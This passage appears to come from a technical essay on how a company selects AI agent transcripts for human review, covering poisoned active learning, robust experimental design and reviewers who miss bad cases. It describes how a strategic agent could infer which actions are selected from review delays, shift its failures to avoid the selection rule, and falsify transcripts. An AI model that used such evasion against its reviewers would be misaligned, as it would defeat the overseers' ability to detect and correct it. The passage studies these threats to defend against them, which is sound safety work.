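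To keep its selection secret, the company must not only let outsiders check its records afterwards but also keep the list of selected cases away from its own agents, some of which may work on the same computer systems. If the company reviews actions before they go ahead, a delay could reveal which ones it has selected. Holding every action for the same time would prevent this but slow down all the agents' work.

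### Mixing selection criteria

Research on poisoned active learning covers cases that an opponent has designed to attract reviewers. In a poisoning attack, someone adds examples that make a program learn badly. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, tested an attacker who adds one example before each choice of what to label, placing it where the program is most uncertain and where its label should be least useful.

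The program learned to separate two groups of artificial data points in one experiment and handwritten fives and sixes in another. In the experiment with digits, always choosing the most uncertain example was the best method without the attack, but it became the worst under attack because the program chose the attacker's example every time. Although all the labels were correct, the attack delayed learning in both experiments, and the delay was much greater on the digits.

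With probability *p*, the remedy chose the example that should most improve the program's predictions; the rest of the time, it chose by uncertainty. Using only the first criterion, the program learned quickly at first but settled on a less accurate rule, partly because that criterion chose too many examples from one group. Between 25% and 75%, raising *p* made the mixture withstand the attack better and made little difference when there was no attack. Random selection also withstood the attack, but the program learned less well with it when there was none.

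A company with 500 reviews could likewise choose 125 cases by uncertainty and 375 by other criteria. Harmless but puzzling cases could then take up at most 125 reviews, unless those criteria also selected them. However, the company would learn more slowly about puzzling cases that turn out to matter.

The experiments are only weak evidence for such a policy. They used simple classifiers and about 200 examples, and the defence was almost the exact opposite of the attack. An attacker who knew about the mixture might choose different examples. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, warn that an opponent who can study a defence before acting has the advantage. They also note that a detector trained on known attacks did poorly against an unknown one.

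### Designing for a model that may be wrong

EIG relies on the company's beliefs twice, first to choose a case and then to interpret its label. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) protect both steps by imagining an opponent who makes the experiment as uninformative as possible. The experimenter chooses a probability for each possible experiment. The opponent sees these probabilities, but not the experiment drawn from them, and changes how the data arise. A maximin design is the set of probabilities that gives the best worst-case result.

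If the opponent could change the data in any way, it would make the labels unrelated to the unknown, and no experiment would provide any information. Abdulsamad and colleagues therefore limit how far the data can depart from the experimenter's beliefs. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

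With this limit, the robust way to update a belief is

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^α,

where α is between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian updating with ordinary EIG, and as α approaches 0, the experimenter learns nothing.

In the earlier example, 100 clean reviews raised the probability that only 0.1% of low-score cases were bad from 50% to 71%. If α is 0.5, they raise it only to 61%, as if the company had done 50 reviews. The company would therefore take longer to conclude that the stratum was safe.

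A suitable budget is hard to choose, especially when failures are rare. In the running example, raising the share of low-score cases that are bad from 0.1% to 0.52% takes 0.006 bits of divergence per label, while removing every bad case from the high-score stratum takes 0.32 bits. A small budget can therefore allow a fivefold increase in rare failures, and a much larger one may still not allow for a high-score stratum with no bad cases. Abdulsamad and colleagues treat α as a judgement made in advance, much like a prior.

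Their opponent also tries to reduce the information in the data, whereas a strategic model might pursue some other aim and hide only what would expose it. The method does choose experiments at random, but mainly to control errors in the calculation.

Other methods deal with specific ways a company's model could be wrong. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) covers corrupted data and wrong assumptions about noise. In one simulation, an experimenter measures signals at different points to locate two hidden objects. When some of the measurements are corrupted, an experimenter using ordinary EIG measures in the wrong places and fails to locate both objects. The robust version locates them by giving less weight to measurements far from the model's predictions.

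Discounting surprising data could be dangerous in safety review. The first bad case in a stratum that the company believes is safe is also surprising, so the method might treat it as an error. Before using such a method, a company would need a rule that sends every surprising bad label to another reviewer. Barlas and colleagues also have to choose how strongly each observation affects the result, and there are few ways to make that choice before any data arrive.

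Tang and colleagues instead change how cases are chosen. Their method selects data that are informative, resemble ordinary cases, and should shift the predictions in a way that offsets the model's existing errors. In their experiments, it did better than methods that selected for informativeness, resemblance to ordinary cases, or both, without the third aim. For review, this would mean spending some of the budget on ordinary transcripts with a low EIG. None of these methods accounts for a strategic opponent that observes the selection rule and moves its failures to avoid it, so a company would still need a minimum rate of random review.

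### Failures that reviewers cannot recognise

Random selection determines which cases people see but doesn't improve their judgement. Suppose that reviewers recognise a share *t* of the bad cases they read and never mistake a good case for a bad one. If the true failure rate is *r*, a random sample gives an average estimate of r × t, whatever the selection probabilities. With 500 uniform random reviews in the running example, the results are:

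| Share of bad cases that reviewers recognise | Average estimated failure rate | Chance of finding at least one bad case |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.47% | About 90% |
| 70% | 0.33% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.05% | 21% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the reviewer would find no misbehaviour even after reviewing all 100,000 transcripts. Deterrence fails too, because the reviewer can't penalise misbehaviour they approve. The random floor, secret draws and mixed criteria all work only if *t* is above zero.

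The labels alone are not enough to estimate *t*, and planted cases help only with failures that resemble them. An estimated failure rate of 0.05% could mean that failures are that rare, or that they are ten times as common and reviewers miss 90% of them.

If reviewers miss most bad cases, the company may do better with fewer, longer reviews. Suppose spending five times as long on each transcript raises *t* from 10% to 70%. The company could then read 100 transcripts instead of 500, but its chance of finding at least one bad case would rise from 21% to 28%.

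Longer reviews help only if the transcript contains evidence of what the agent did. When agents can falsify transcripts, reviewers also need records the agents can't alter, such as logs from separate computers. Collecting and comparing these records takes time, which further reduces how many cases people can review.
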